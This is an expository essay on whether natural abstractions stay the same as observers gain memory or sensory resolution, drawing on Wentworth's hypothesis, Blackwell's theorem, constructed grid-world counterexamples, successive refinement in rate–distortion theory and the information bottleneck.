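# Whether natural abstractions stay the same as observers become more capable or see more finely

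## What a natural abstraction is and what counts as staying the same

A natural abstraction is a coarse summary of some part of the world that many different kinds of minds can be expected to arrive at. The AI alignment researcher John Wentworth proposed the natural abstraction hypothesis, the conjecture that the world contains a broad class of such summaries and that most ordinary human concepts are among them. Whether the summaries stay the same when an observer gains memory, sharper senses or skill is a further question, and answering it requires defining "the same" carefully.

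### The hypothesis and the claim at issue

In the AXRP podcast interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth gives the example of a water bottle. It contains an astronomical number of particles, but six numbers are enough to specify its position and orientation, with a few more for the lid. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses the example of a gas at thermal equilibrium. Chunks of the gas that are far apart all have the same temperature, and once you know that temperature, the detailed motion of the particles in one chunk doesn't help you predict another.

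In the AXRP interview, Wentworth states the hypothesis as the claim that many different agents under selection pressure converge on roughly the same abstractions, and that these are mostly the ones humans use. Wentworth also says that the abstractions come mostly from information that is relevant at a distance, since little of what is true of any small chunk of the universe affects anything far away. A short slide summary by Wentworth adds that something like this has to hold fairly often for science to work as it does.

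Wentworth's best-known argument for convergence is that babies learn the word "apple" from one or two examples. Learning by brute force which of all possible images contain an apple would take, on his rough count, two to the power of a million labelled pictures, so babies must already have a short list of candidate concepts before they hear the word. The argument is a good one for humans, but they all have very similar brains. *Natural Abstractions*, a review of Wentworth's work, therefore counts similarity between human minds as only weak evidence about minds in general.

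The same review splits the idea of convergence into narrower claims, three of which matter here. The first is that most cognitive systems learn subsets of one fairly small stock of information. The second is that the abstractions they draw from it form a roughly discrete set. For a rotating gear, the set includes speed and temperature but not the endless weighted mixtures of the two. The third is that general-purpose systems can learn any abstraction in the set once it becomes relevant, as a person who has never seen snow picks up the concept after a few encounters. A defender of the hypothesis combined these claims in a reply to the critical essay *Abstractions are not Natural*, arguing that any environment has a "specific, discrete set" of natural abstractions, that a fully general and capable agent must be able to use nearly all of them, and that a narrower or weaker agent typically uses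 some of them.

This claim covers how an observer's abstractions change as well as whether observers agree. If it is right, an observer that becomes more capable adds new abstractions without having to replace its old ones with incompatible ones. The reviewers caution that larger systems may track things in more detail than human cognition can handle.

Researchers who study a neural network's internals need to know whether a concept found in a small model will still exist in recognisable form in a larger one. Someone who gives an agent a goal about trees or people needs the agent's concepts of them to keep their meaning as the agent learns.

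### Three things that can change

"A stronger observer" can mean at least three things. *Capacity* is the number of distinct internal states, or equivalently the number of bits, that an observer can use for its summary. *Signal resolution* is how finely the incoming signal distinguishes states of the world before the observer summarises it. *Capability* is how well the observer performs its tasks, and it often rises with the other two.

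*Abstractions are not Natural* gives hypothetical examples of how signal and capacity matter. A system with a colour camera may form the concept "blue", while an otherwise identical system with a black-and-white camera cannot, because it receives a different signal. For capacity, the essay describes a game on a grid of 36 pixels in which an agent scores points for black pixels in the top half and white pixels in the bottom half. A program with unlimited memory can store the right action for each pixel. A program under pressure to be short will group the pixels into "top half" and "bottom half", so here the abstraction exists because memory is scarce. For capability, the reply already mentioned gives the example of infrared and radio, which humans cannot see but which became useful concepts as human abilities grew.

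A small example shows the difference between capacity and resolution exactly. Suppose the state of the world is a whole number from 0 to 11, with all twelve equally likely. A sensor reports only which quarter the number lies in (0–2, 3–5, 6–8 or 9–11), and an observer has two internal states. The observer can sort the four possible readings into two groups in 7 ways. If the sensor instead reports the number itself and the observer's memory stays the same, the number of possible two-way groupings rises to 2,047. One of these separates odd numbers from even, which no observer could do with the old sensor, however much memory it had. With the old sensor, an observer that already has four internal states, one for each reading, would have no use for a fifth.

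So a proof that abstractions survive a sharper signal does not show that they survive a larger memory, and a proof about memory does not cover the case where new distinctions become visible. Capability can increase without any of these changes, because an observer can keep its sensor and its two internal states and do better by learning which action suits each state.

The reasons for expecting convergence also depend on the kind of change. *Approximate Homomorphisms and Convergent Representations in Transducers* (2026) lists several hypotheses about why trained networks might come to represent things alike. The simplicity-bias hypothesis is that the usual training method tends to settle on structurally simple representations, whatever the task. The multitask hypothesis is that fewer representations can serve many tasks than can serve one, so more demanding goals leave fewer good options.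 The multitask hypothesis is about capability, and neither hypothesis is about sharper senses. The multitask hypothesis also gives no reason to think that more memory alone would bring two systems together, and in the pixel game more memory removes the pressure to abstract.

### Partitions, bits and latents

We need a common way to describe summaries in order to compare an observer's summary before and after a change. A *partition* sorts all possible states into non-empty groups so that each state is in exactly one group. Ellerman (2021), in *Introduction to Logical Entropy and Its Relationship to Shannon Entropy*, calls these groups blocks. Every observer with fewer internal states than the world has states induces a partition, because it can't distinguish two world states that leave it in the same internal state. The essay *Natural Abstraction* treats an agent's abstractions as partitions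 and counts two of them as the same if they differ only in labels, as when one observer files the numbers 0 to 5 under "low" and another files them under "A".

One partition *refines* another if each block of the coarser one is a union of blocks of the finer one. Anyone who knows the fine block can then work out the coarse block without error. As Gottwald and Braun (2024) stress in *On the Structure of Information*, refinement is only a partial order, so for many pairs of partitions, neither refines the other.

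*Entropy* measures the total information in a summary. If a summary's blocks have probabilities *p*, its entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the blocks, in bits. Ellerman reads it as the average minimum number of yes/no splits needed to make all the partition's distinctions. Splitting the twelve numbers into halves gives 1 bit, splitting them into quarters gives 2, and knowing the number exactly gives about 3.6.

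*Mutual information* measures how much knowing one summary reduces uncertainty about another. It is the entropy of summary A minus the average entropy that remains in A once B is known: I(A;B) = H(A) − H(A|B). Swapping A and B does not change it, and it is zero exactly when the two are statistically independent.

Equal entropy does not show that two summaries are the same. Gottwald and Braun trace this point to Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, who observed that two sources can produce information at the same rate without producing the same information. For example, whether a number from 0 to 11 is in the lower or upper half is 1 bit of information about it, and so is whether it is odd or even, but knowing one does not help predict the other.

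A *latent* is a variable in an observer's model that the observer does not see directly but uses to explain what it does see. The bias of a die is a latent that explains a long run of rolls, and temperature is a latent that explains the motions in separate chunks of gas. If each state of the world fixes the value of a latent, the latent defines a partition of those states, with one block for each value. If the state fixes the value only roughly, the blocks have blurred edges, but entropy and mutual information still apply. Two observers can make identical predictions using different latents. To say when translation between such observers is guaranteed, Wentworth and Lorell define a "natural latent". It makes the parts of a system independent once its value is known, and its value can be worked out from each part alone.

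### Four outcomes, on the numbers 0 to 11

Suppose an observer starts with summary A, which splits the range into halves, 0–5 and 6–11, and has a different summary, B, after a change. There are four cases to tell apart.

- **Identical:** each summary determines the other, so H(A|B) and H(B|A) are both zero.
- **Refined:** B determines A but A does not determine B, so only H(A|B) is zero.
- **Overlapping:** the two share some information, but neither determines the other.
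- **Orthogonal:** the two share no information, so I(A;B) is zero.

(If A determines B but B does not determine A, the observer has coarsened its summary, which is refinement run backwards.)

It helps to count the pairs of numbers a summary distinguishes, as well as its bits. Splitting the numbers into halves distinguishes 36 pairs, since it separates each of the six low numbers from each of the six high ones. A new summary can keep all of those distinctions or lose some.

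| New summary | Its entropy | Shared with halves | Of the 36 old distinctions, kept | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halves under new names | 1 bit | 1 bit | 36 | identical |
| Quarters | 2 bits | 1 bit | 36 | refined |
| Thirds (0–3, 4–7, 8–11) | 1.58 bits | 0.67 bit | 32 | overlapping |
| Odd/even | 1 bit | 0 bits | 18 | orthogonal |

Quarters are the easy case, because the observer sees more than before and can still recover everything it used to know. But refinement guarantees only that the old summary can be recovered, not that it is explicitly represented inside the observer. The program that stores an action for each of 36 pixels makes a finer division than top half against bottom half, and one can compute the half from the pixel, yet nothing inside the program corresponds to "top half" as a unit.

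Thirds share 2/3 of a bit with halves. A number in 0–3 is certainly low and a number in 8–11 is certainly high, but a number in 4–7 is equally likely to be either. That middle group comes up a third of the time and leaves one bit of doubt, so on average 1/3 of a bit remains out of the original 1 bit. The four lost distinctions are the pairs in the middle group that straddle the boundary between the halves, such as 5 and 6. A less obvious loss is that no non-trivial yes/no question exists that both observers can always answer with certainty, even though they share 2/3 of a bit on average. Their finest common coarsening, Gottwald and Braun's term for the partition that holds whatever both observers can know for certain, is a single block containing all twelve numbers.

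The odd/even split preserves none of the old knowledge. Learning that a number is odd leaves it exactly as likely to be low as high, and the 18 surviving distinctions are what we would expect from a two-way split made without regard to whether numbers are low or high.

Having more bits does not by itself make refinement more likely. Quarters carry more information than thirds (2 bits against 1.58), but an observer that moves from thirds to quarters can no longer always tell whether the number is below 4, because 3 now shares a group with 4 and 5. *Natural Abstraction* gives the general rule that one deterministic summary serves at least as well as another, whatever the agent's aims, only if it contains all of the other's information, so containing a greater amount of information is not enough.

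What these outcomes mean for the claim about weaker and stronger observers depends on whether one compares single variables or whole summaries. Two weak observers of a gear might track one variable each, speed for one and temperature for the other. Their summaries could be orthogonal without contradicting the hypothesis, since both variables belong to the proposed set. Similarly, an observer that keeps halves and adds odd/even has acquired an orthogonal variable, but its whole summary now has four blocks of three numbers each and refines the old one. The claim has a problem when a stronger observer's whole summary no longer determines what a weaker one's did, and the problem is serious if the lost information looked like a good natural abstraction, as temperature does.

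Orthogonality, unlike refinement, also depends on how often each state occurs. If the numbers 6, 8 and 10 never came up and the other nine stayed equally likely, every high number would be odd, so knowing whether a number was odd or even would give about a quarter of a bit of information about which half it was in. Knowing its quarter would still determine its half. A measured change in how much information two summaries share can therefore come from a change in the data, even if neither observer changes how they divide up the world.

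## Constructed worlds in which the best abstraction changes with capacity

When an observer gains memory, its new best summary can contain nothing of its old one. The essay *Natural Abstraction*, published in October 2023 under the username paulom, constructs small worlds where this happens. In one of them, observers with four internal states all do best with the same summary, whatever their goals, while observers with five all do best with another that shares no information with it.

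### The model

The world is in one of a finite number of states. An *encoder* turns the state into one of a limited number of signals, and the observer then chooses an action knowing only the signal. The number of signals is the observer's capacity. A *utility function* scores the result, and each utility function represents a different goal. An encoder's value for a goal is the average score the observer gets when it chooses the best action for each signal.

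Encoders may be random, but for any single goal some deterministic encoder does at least as well, so the best encoders are partitions of the world's states. Capacity matters only when there are fewer signals than states and fewer signals than actions. Otherwise, the observer can take the best action in every state.

Even with a single goal, the best partitions at different sizes can be unrelated. Suppose an observer of a grid with three rows and four columns earns 4 points for correctly naming a cell's row or 5 points for correctly naming its column. With three signals, the observer should track rows, which earns 4 points every time. Tracking columns would earn only 3.75 points on average, because three signals can single out only three of the four columns. With four signals, tracking columns earns 5 points every time. The best partition therefore switches from rows to columns, even though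 a cell's row gives no information about its column.

The essay also finds limits on how the best partition can change. If the uniquely best partitions at two sizes both cut the same set of states into the same number of pieces, they must cut it the same way. Each added signal also raises the score until the observer is doing as well as possible. This holds even for a safe that has a five-bit code and explodes on a wrong guess, where knowing only part of the code is useless. An observer with two signals can use one for "the code is exactly 00000" and the other for "leave it alone", which lets it open the safe one time in 32.

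### Why goals need a shared world before they can agree

The natural abstraction hypothesis is about agents with many different goals, so we need to know when one encoder is better than another for all of them. The statistician David Blackwell answered this in 1951. His theorem uses the idea of a *garbling*, which is a signal that one can produce from another signal, possibly with added noise, without looking at the world again. *Multi-agent decision making* (2026) gives the definition in symbols. If the first encoder sends signal *d* in state *s* with probability σ(*d*|*s*), the second encoder is a garbling of it when

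σ′(*d*′|*s*) = Σ κ(*d*, *d*′) σ(*d*|*s*),

where the sum runs over the signals *d*, and κ(*d*, *d*′) is the probability of replacing *d* with *d*′. The important point is that κ does not depend on *s*.

According to Blackwell's theorem, encoder A is at least as good as encoder B for every goal exactly when B is a garbling of A. *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) gives another equivalent condition, that whatever actions are available, every pattern of states and actions achievable with B is also achievable with A.

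If you can compute my signal from yours, you can do whatever I do. Conversely, if my partition separates two states that yours puts together, mine is better for a goal that rewards only treating those two states differently. So for partitions without noise, being at least as good for every goal is the same as being a refinement. The general proof of the theorem also covers noisy encoders, using a geometric argument to construct a goal that favours whichever encoder can do something the other cannot.

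Like refinement, this ranking leaves many pairs unranked. *Representable Markov Categories and Comparison of Statistical Experiments in Categorical Probability* (2020) describes it as a test of whether two encodings can be compared at all and, if so, which one unambiguously keeps more information. Two different partitions with the same number of groups never refine each other, so each is better than the other for some goal. There are about 45 billion ways to divide the twenty cells of a 4-by-5 grid into four groups. If goals can reward any combination of state and action, each of those divisions is the unique best one for some goal, so no four-group summary could count as natural.

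Comparing encoders by which does better for most goals, rather than for every goal, can fail to rank them. *Natural Abstraction* gives three encoders for a world with three states where the first beats the second for most goals, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first. Comparing averages over goals avoids such cycles. The essay proves that one encoder does at least as well as another on average if it can reach everything the other can, after relabeling outcomes, and the goals are drawn from a distribution that treats the relabeled outcomes alike.

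Another way to make the same summary best for every goal is to restrict what the goals can depend on. The essay first assumes that all goals concern a particular system, and that the world's state matters only through what it reveals about that system. The same partition is then ideal for every goal, because it makes every distinction relevant to the system and no others. But if the observer has too few signals for that partition, no single summary is best for all goals.

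Which encoder ranks higher also depends on which distinctions can matter to a goal. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) proves that one signal can beat another for every goal when we describe the world coarsely, but not when we describe it finely. Suppose two instruments report whether a number from 1 to 20 is in the lower or upper half. P is wrong 20% of the time, whatever the number. Q is always right except about 10, which it always puts in the upper half. Q is better for any goal that depends only on the half. But for a goal that depends on telling 10 apart from the upper numbers, P helps and Q is useless.

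The essay adds a *shared world*, a fixed rule that determines which outcome follows from each state and action, so that different goals can use the same compressed summary. A goal can now be any ranking of outcomes, but it cannot value a state or an action apart from its outcome. Very different goals therefore depend on the same facts about what each action does in each state.

### The 4-by-5 grid

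The state is one of twenty equally likely cells in a grid with four rows and five columns. There are eleven possible outcomes, which are ten targets and failure. Each action specifies a target and either a row or a column. If the column is correct, the action always produces the target. If the row is correct, it produces the target 99% of the time and otherwise fails. If the specified row or column is wrong, the action always fails.

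Each signal leads to one action, and each action can succeed only within a single row or a single column. So we can find the best scheme by comparing ways to divide the signals between rows and columns. The table gives the chance of success for an observer that wants one particular target. We calculated the percentages in this and the following examples from the rules, except for the 1% failure rate, which comes from the essay.

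| Signals spent on columns | Success with 4 signals | Success with 5 signals |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99% | 99% (one signal is spare) |
| 1 | 79.4% | 99.2% |
| 2 | 69.7% | 84.6% |
| 3 | 69.9% | 79.8% |
| 4 | 80% | 85.0% |
| 5 | not possible | 100% |

With four signals, an observer that identifies rows succeeds 99% of the time. An observer that identifies columns succeeds 80% of the time, because four columns cover only sixteen of the twenty cells. With five signals, the observer can identify every column and never fails.

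The best five-signal scheme that still relies on rows assigns the fifth signal to one column and uses row signals for all other cells. The observer then succeeds every time on four cells and 99% of the time on the other sixteen, for an overall success rate of 99.2%. However, the observer no longer knows the row for cells in the chosen column. If the observer must always know the row, the best use of a fifth signal is to identify the column of one particular cell, which gives 99.05%.

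The same partition is best whichever target the observer wants, because every action is available for every target. If the observer most wants to fail, all partitions are equally good, because it can fail on purpose by naming the wrong condition or, under the essay's rules, a nonexistent fifth row. So at size 4, rows are at least as good as any alternative for every goal, and strictly better for some. At size 5, the same is true of columns.

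Knowing the row gives 2 bits of information about the cell and knowing the column gives about 2.3 bits, but neither gives any information about the other. An observer that has switched to columns can guess the row correctly only one time in four, the same as chance.

The same switch occurs even when the world is fully predictable. The essay describes such a version, in which each cell comes in a hundred variants and naming the row works in all but one of them.

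The best partition can also switch more than once. Suppose the grid has three dimensions, with sizes 4, 5 and 6, and actions matched to them fail 2%, 1% and 0% of the time, respectively. The best partition then follows the first dimension when there are four signals, the second when there are five and the third when there are six, and none of these partitions gives any information about the others. According to the essay, such a chain can be made as long as one likes.

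### Whether the switch depends on the 1%

The result does not depend on a finely chosen number, even though the gain is only from 99% to 100%. It still holds when the failure rate for rows is higher.

| Failure rate for rows | Rows, 4 signals | Columns, 4 signals | Best scheme using rows, 5 signals | Columns, 5 signals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 80% | 99.2% | 100% |
| 10% | 90% | 80% | 92% | 100% |
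| 19% | 81% | 80% | 84.8% | 100% |
| 25% | 75% | 80% | 83.8% (four columns and one row) | 100% |

Any failure rate above zero and below 20% produces the same switch. At 19%, moving to columns gains about 15 points over the best scheme that still uses rows. Above 20%, the observer doesn't switch, because columns are already the better choice with four signals. It can put two of the five columns in one group and separate them when it gets a fifth signal, which is ordinary refinement.

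The failure rate does matter if memory use is penalized. At a 1% failure rate, each of the first four signals adds 24.75 points and the fifth adds only 1. If the penalty is, say, 5 points per signal, the observer stops at four and keeps its rows even when more memory is available. At 19%, the first four signals add 20.25 points each and the fifth adds 19, so the observer would stop at rows only if the penalty were between 19 and 20.25 points.

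Deducting points for memory use can also prevent the coarser abstraction from ever appearing. In another of the essay's examples, the grid has two rows and three columns, and the observer can do nothing for 0 points, name the row for 8 or name the column for 21, with a penalty of 1,000 for a wrong answer. The best average score is 0 with one signal, 8 with two (using rows) and 21 with three (using columns), so the second signal adds 8 points and the third adds 13. If each extra signal reduces the score by the same fixed amount, the observer will use either one signal or three, whatever that amount is, and will never stop at rows.

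A more serious doubt concerns how an observer would get from one partition to the other, since the model compares the best schemes but does not include learning. In the five-signal column of the first table, an observer that begins with rows and reassigns one signal at a time improves from 99% to 99.2%, then has to fall to 79.8% before it can reach 100%. If it accepts only improvements, it will stay with rows and one odd column indefinitely. A new observer that starts with five signals has no earlier scheme to change. Two observers with the same capacity could therefore end up with different abstractions because of their histories, and an observer that grows gradually might keep its old abstraction long after a better one becomes available.

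The grid also shows what can happen when the senses improve and memory stays fixed. According to the essay, adding an imperfect sensor between the world and the encoder only rules out encoders that need information the sensor doesn't provide. Suppose an observer has five signals throughout, but its sensor reports only the row. It has to use rows and succeeds 99% of the time. If a sharper sensor then reports the exact cell, the observer can use columns, which are best for every goal. The sharper sensor provides everything the old one did, but the best five-signal summary of its output leaves out the row.

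### A world where the larger partitions refine the smaller one

In the essay's second world, one partition is best for every goal at size 4. From size 5 to size 13 the best partition depends on the goal, and at size 14 one partition is again best for every goal. The larger partitions all refine the size-4 partition.

Its state is a cell in a grid of four rows and ten columns, and there are again ten targets. An action that names the correct row produces any chosen target 99% of the time. A second kind of action always produces its target, but only in cells in that target's column and only if it also names the correct row. Under this rule, all forty cells respond differently to the available actions, so complete agreement would return only at 40 signals, whereas the essay gives 14. A small change to the rule reproduces the essay's numbers, and what follows uses the changed rule.

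Suppose each target has a single special cell in which an exact action produces that target with certainty. The ten special cells are spread over the four rows so that every row also has ordinary cells. Naming the row still works 99% of the time in every cell.

With four signals, every observer does best with rows. With five, each observer gives the extra signal to the special cell for the target it wants, so an observer that wants target 7 and one that wants target 3 use different partitions. With thirteen, a partition can keep the four rows and pick out nine special cells, but an observer whose goal depends on the tenth then does worse than it could. With fourteen, a partition can separate all ten special cells and what remains of the four rows, so the same partition is again best for every goal.

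Any observer that wants one of the ten targets still has to keep every signal within a single row, because a signal that mixed cells from two rows would make it fail in at least one of them. It can therefore always recover the row from its finer summary.

The disagreement also makes little difference to the chance of success. The fourth signal raises it by 24.75 points, and the fifth by 0.025 points, since it removes a 1% risk in one cell out of forty. Almost any penalty on memory use would keep all the observers at the four rows. According to the essay, practically useful natural abstractions would need to behave this way. Different goals lead to the same abstraction at a capacity far below that needed for a full description of the world, extra capacity adds little, and whatever it adds keeps the shared abstraction intact.

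### How much the examples prove

The 4-by-5 grid is a counterexample, under modest assumptions, to the general claim that a better-equipped observer's best summary always contains a weaker observer's. It does not show how often such switches happen, and *Natural Abstraction* acknowledges that its worlds were built to produce the desired behaviour. The paper conjectures that conditions under which abstractions of different sizes are usually related are not too hard to find, but doubts that realistic conditions would rule out unrelated abstractions altogether.

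The switch in the 4-by-5 grid requires rows and columns to be rival ways to reach the same outcomes, with either sufficient alone. If naming the row instead gave a 50% chance of success and naming both the row and the column gave 100%, an observer with four signals would still track rows. With a fifth, it would keep the rows and also identify one cell exactly, raising its overall chance of success to 52.5%. Each further signal would identify another cell. Here the column is useful only to someone who already knows the row, so more capacity refines the row abstraction rather than replacing it. How often real-world abstractions are rivals like this is an open question. Rate–distortion theory, which studies the best lossy description of a given length, has more general results on when a coarse description can be refined into a finer one.

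The essay also acknowledges that the model's world states are bare items in a set, without parts, distances, similarity or any real passage of time. Since a grid cell has no parts that could be far from each other, we can't ask whether its row is the kind of information that matters at a distance, which is where Wentworth expects natural abstractions to come from. The model neither supports nor excludes the possibility that, in a world made of many interacting parts, the variables that matter at a distance rarely compete as abstractions.

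The model also ignores the computation needed to choose a signal or action, and the observer always chooses the best action. If columns were much harder to recognise than rows, a real observer might keep to rows even if it had room for columns.

A defender of the hypothesis could also fairly say that the natural abstractions in the grid are always the row and the column, and that observers with different capacities use different ones. This fits the claim that weaker agents use only some of the available abstractions, but it gives less support to the claim that a stronger agent can use nearly all of them. An observer with twenty signals could track both row and column, but it has no reason to keep the row because it succeeds every time with the column alone.

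A weaker hypothesis fits the grid more easily. *Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis* compares shared abstractions to the similar bodies of sharks, dolphins and the extinct ichthyosaurs, which evolved separately under similar pressures. On this view, different systems often arrive at the same abstraction but can stop agreeing when the architecture or the training pressure changes. Observers in the grid agree completely at four signals and again at five, but the abstraction they share at four does not predict the one they share at five.

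A reply by Wentworth gives a reason to doubt that capacity limits concepts in the way the model assumes. A reader had asked him what happens when even the short summary of something is too large for a human or other agent to reason about, and suspected that each agent's values would then decide what it keeps, making different agents' concepts less alike. Wentworth answered that the typical pattern of DNA sequences in a kind of tree is a good summary, because it explains what separate trees have in common, but is far too long for anyone to hold in mind. People can still recognise that the pattern exists, refer to it, and work out what it would predict and how to measure it. In Wentworth's terms, they have a pointer to the abstraction and can use it without following it, that is, without bringing the whole pattern to mind.

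Applied to the grid, the reply shows that an observer with four signals can still have the concept of a column. It could understand that columns exist and that it would never fail if it knew which one it was in. The model allows this because only information about the present state has to pass through the four signals, while the observer's choice of policy can reflect any amount of background understanding. A change in the best partition therefore changes what the observer keeps track of from moment to moment, but not necessarily what it can think about.

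The DNA reply doesn't prevent the loss of information. After switching to columns, the observer may still know what a row is, but it can't tell which row it is in without looking again. That could matter a great deal for a goal defined in terms of rows. *Natural Abstraction* calls the DNA reply intuitively compelling but notes that nobody has yet modelled how it would work. It also asks whether some concepts might be so large that an agent can't store even a pointer to them, and whether others might have consequences too complicated to reason about without the full summary.

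## Compression theory: when coarse descriptions nest inside finer ones

Rate–distortion theory, a branch of information theory, finds the best lossy description of something at each length. If we treat an observer's capacity as the length of description it can store, the theory gives the observer's best summary at each capacity. It also gives an exact condition for when the best short description can be extended into the best longer one, whereas the grid world only showed that this can fail.

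### The best description at each length

A *source* produces items X, such as numbers or symbols, and a description X̂ stands in for each item. A *distortion* measure d(x, x̂) scores how bad it is to have x̂ in place of x, for instance by squaring the difference. The *rate* is the amount of information the description carries about the item, in bits. The rate–distortion function gives the lowest rate that keeps the average distortion within a limit D:

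R(D) = min I(X; X̂), over all ways of choosing X̂ from X whose average distortion is at most D.

The same curve also gives the smallest error possible for each number of bits. If X has a normal distribution with variance σ² and the distortion is squared error, then R(D) = ½ log₂(σ²/D), so each extra bit divides the error by four.

The descriptions at two points on this curve may be unrelated. Equitz and Cover (1991), in *Successive Refinement of Information*, asked when they are related. Suppose a sender describes an item as well as possible with a few bits, then later adds more bits. The problem is *successively refinable* if the two messages together are always as accurate as the best single description of the same total length.

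### Halves, thirds and quarters

The best coarse description does not nest inside the best finer one even in the simple case of a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. An observer with two internal states does best to split the range at 1/2 and guess the middle of whichever half the number is in. A cell of width *w* contributes *w*³/12 to the mean squared error, so the two halves give 1/48, or about 0.0208. With three states, the best splits are at 1/3 and 2/3, and the error falls to 0.0093. If the observer has to keep its old split at 1/2, its best use of a third state is to cut one half into two equal parts. The error is then 0.0130, about 41% higher than with the best three-state splits.

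As with the numbers 0 to 11, halves and thirds overlap without nesting, so the observer gets a better estimate but can no longer tell which half contains a value between 1/3 and 2/3.

With a fourth state, the best cells are quarters, which refine the halves but not the thirds. In general, the best *m* cells nest inside the best *n* cells only when *n* is a multiple of *m*. If an observer keeps its existing boundaries and adds each new state by halving one of its widest cells, it returns to the optimum each time its number of states doubles. In between, its error is never more than about 41% above the best possible. So for this source, keeping old concepts increases the error by a limited amount, and not at all if the observer's memory grows by whole bits.

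The best descriptions don't always nest, even when each one adds a whole bit. Equitz and Cover give the example of a single number drawn from a standard bell curve. The best one-bit description records whether the number is positive or negative, with an error of 0.3634. The best two-bit description keeps that split and adds boundaries at about ±0.98. The best three-bit description has boundaries at 0 and near ±0.50, ±1.05 and ±1.75. It doesn't refine the two-bit description because it lacks the boundaries at ±0.98. So an observer can make the best use of three bits only if it knows in advance that it will have three.

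This problem disappears if the observer describes many such numbers together. With long blocks of independent, normally distributed numbers, one bit per number brings the error down to 0.25, and successive refinement is always possible. So an observer that has to summarise one thing at a time may need to redraw its boundaries when an observer that encodes thousands together would not.

### The condition for refinement

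Equitz and Cover proved that for long blocks, a coarse description X̂₁ can be refined into a finer one X̂₂ exactly when the best descriptions at the two levels can be linked so that

p(x̂₁, x̂₂ | x) = p(x̂₂ | x) p(x̂₁ | x̂₂).

The coarse description is a garbling of the fine one, in Blackwell's sense. The best codes then form a tree, with coarse descriptions near the root and finer ones on the branches.

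Three kinds of problem meet the condition. One is the bell curve with error measured by squared distance. The coarse description leaves an error that is also bell-shaped, and the extra bits describe part of that error. Another is the Laplacian distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the bell curve, with error measured by absolute distance.

The condition also holds for any source with finitely many symbols if distortion is just the share of wrong answers. Suppose 50% of the animals in a shelter are dogs, 30% are cats and 20% are ferrets, and we want to name each animal correctly as often as possible. With no information, the best guess is always "dog", which is wrong half the time. At error rates between 50% and 40%, the best descriptions use only "dog" and "cat". They add "ferret" only when the error rate must be below 40%. More capacity adds a category here, and the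 finer description still contains all the information in the coarser one.

Equitz and Cover also constructed a source whose best coarse descriptions do not always nest inside its best finer ones. The source produces 1, 2 or 3, where 1 and 3 are equally likely and 2 is rare (less than about 17%), and the distortion is the distance between the true value and the description. When the observer knows almost nothing, 2 is a useful description because it is never off by more than one. With slightly more information, the best description stops using 2. If 2 comes up 10% of the time, the best descriptions leave it out at every rate between about 0.04 and 0.79 bits per symbol.

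In that range the description carries no information about whether X is 2, since that chance is 10% whether the description is 1 or 3. The cruder description did carry a little of that information, so the better one can't contain the cruder one. The loss is tiny, because the cruder description is less than 0.04 bits. Still, the better-equipped observer should give up something the weaker one knew.

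The same source is refinable if we measure error only by counting wrong answers, as is every source with finitely many symbols. So refinability depends on how we measure error as well as on the source.

### The information bottleneck

In rate–distortion theory, someone has to choose the distortion measure. The *information bottleneck* method replaces that choice with a target variable Y that the observer wants to predict. The observer sees X, keeps a summary T, and pays a price for each bit it keeps. It tries to make

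I(T; Y) − price × I(T; X)

as large as possible. As *Separable Computation of Information Measures* (2025) points out, this is still a form of rate–distortion theory. The distortion is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another, here applied to predictions of Y made with and without the full detail of X.

If the penalty on the information T holds about X is 1 or more, no summary beats an empty one, because T can't hold more information about Y than about X. As the penalty falls, the best summary changes smoothly until the penalty reaches certain critical values, where the summary gains a new internal state or dimension. Researchers call these changes bifurcations or phase transitions.

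*Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables* (Chechik, Globerson and colleagues, 2005) solved the case where X and Y follow a joint bell curve in several dimensions. The best summary is a noisy linear projection: the observer picks out certain directions in X and records the position along each with some noise. As the penalty on recording information about X falls, the observer keeps the directions it already uses, records them more precisely, and adds a new direction at each critical value of the penalty.

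For example, suppose X has two independent parts. The first has a correlation of 0.9 with its counterpart in Y and the second has a correlation of 0.6. The initial return on storing each part, in bits of prediction per bit stored, is the square of its correlation, which is 0.81 for the first part and 0.36 for the second. An observer that requires a return above 0.81 keeps nothing, and one that requires between 0.36 and 0.81 records only the first part. The return falls as the record becomes more precise. After about 1.46 bits, the return on the first part has also fallen to 0.36, and from then on the observer records both.

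An observer with 1 bit and an observer with 3 bits therefore agree about the first part, and the second has also learned about something else, as the natural abstraction hypothesis predicts. This result doesn't depend on using mutual information. In *Generalized Information Bottleneck for Gaussian Variables*, Ngampruetikorn and Schwab (2023) replaced it with other measures of dependence and found a similar series of transitions.

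### How often bottleneck summaries nest

Outside the Gaussian case, the evidence is mixed. *The Multi-layer Information Bottleneck Problem* (Yang, Piantanida and Gündüz, 2017) studies a chain of summaries in which each stage can have its own target. It proves successive refinement for Gaussian models and some binary sources, and gives a counterexample where successive refinement fails.

In *Exact and Soft Successive Refinement of the Information Bottleneck*, Charvin, Catenacci Volpi and Polani (2023) keep the target fixed and increase the capacity. They compare the question to a school curriculum, where students sometimes have to unlearn a beginner's version of a subject even though it was the best one for anyone stopping there.

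Refinement has been proved to always hold in three cases: when X and Y are both binary, when they are jointly Gaussian, and when X completely determines Y. The Gaussian result follows from a property that earlier work had connected to renormalisation in physics. The third result is less informative than it sounds, because the summary used in the proof just reports Y some of the time and a blank the rest of the time, and extra capacity only makes the blanks rarer.

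For other cases, Charvin and colleagues found a geometric test. Each internal state of an observer corresponds to a set of probabilities for the possible values of X. If X has three possible values, each set is a point in a triangle whose corners represent certainty about one value. If the coarse summary nests inside the finer one, its sets of probabilities are averages of the finer summary's sets, so every coarse point lies inside the shape spanned by the fine points.

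With two internal states, that shape is a line segment. As capacity grows, the two endpoints move outwards, and if their paths curve even slightly, the old endpoints no longer lie on the new segment. Charvin and colleagues tested randomly generated problems with three values each for X and Y, and this happened in most of them. When a third state appears, the segment becomes a triangle, which often contains the earlier segment, though sometimes only after capacity has grown much further.

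Exact refinement therefore often fails, but not by much. Charvin and colleagues measured the least information about X that the coarse summary must contain but the finer one lacks, as a share of all the information in both. This loss was typically around 1% for the worst pair of capacities in each problem, and never more than 5.4%. It did not seem to grow with problem size, in tests with up to 20 values of X and 10 of Y. It was often largest just before a new internal state appeared and then dropped sharply.

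These figures are reassuring compared with the total loss in the purpose-built grid world. But Charvin and colleagues drew their problems at random, and real-world problems are neither random nor purpose-built. They also caution that their results may not carry over to more complex settings.
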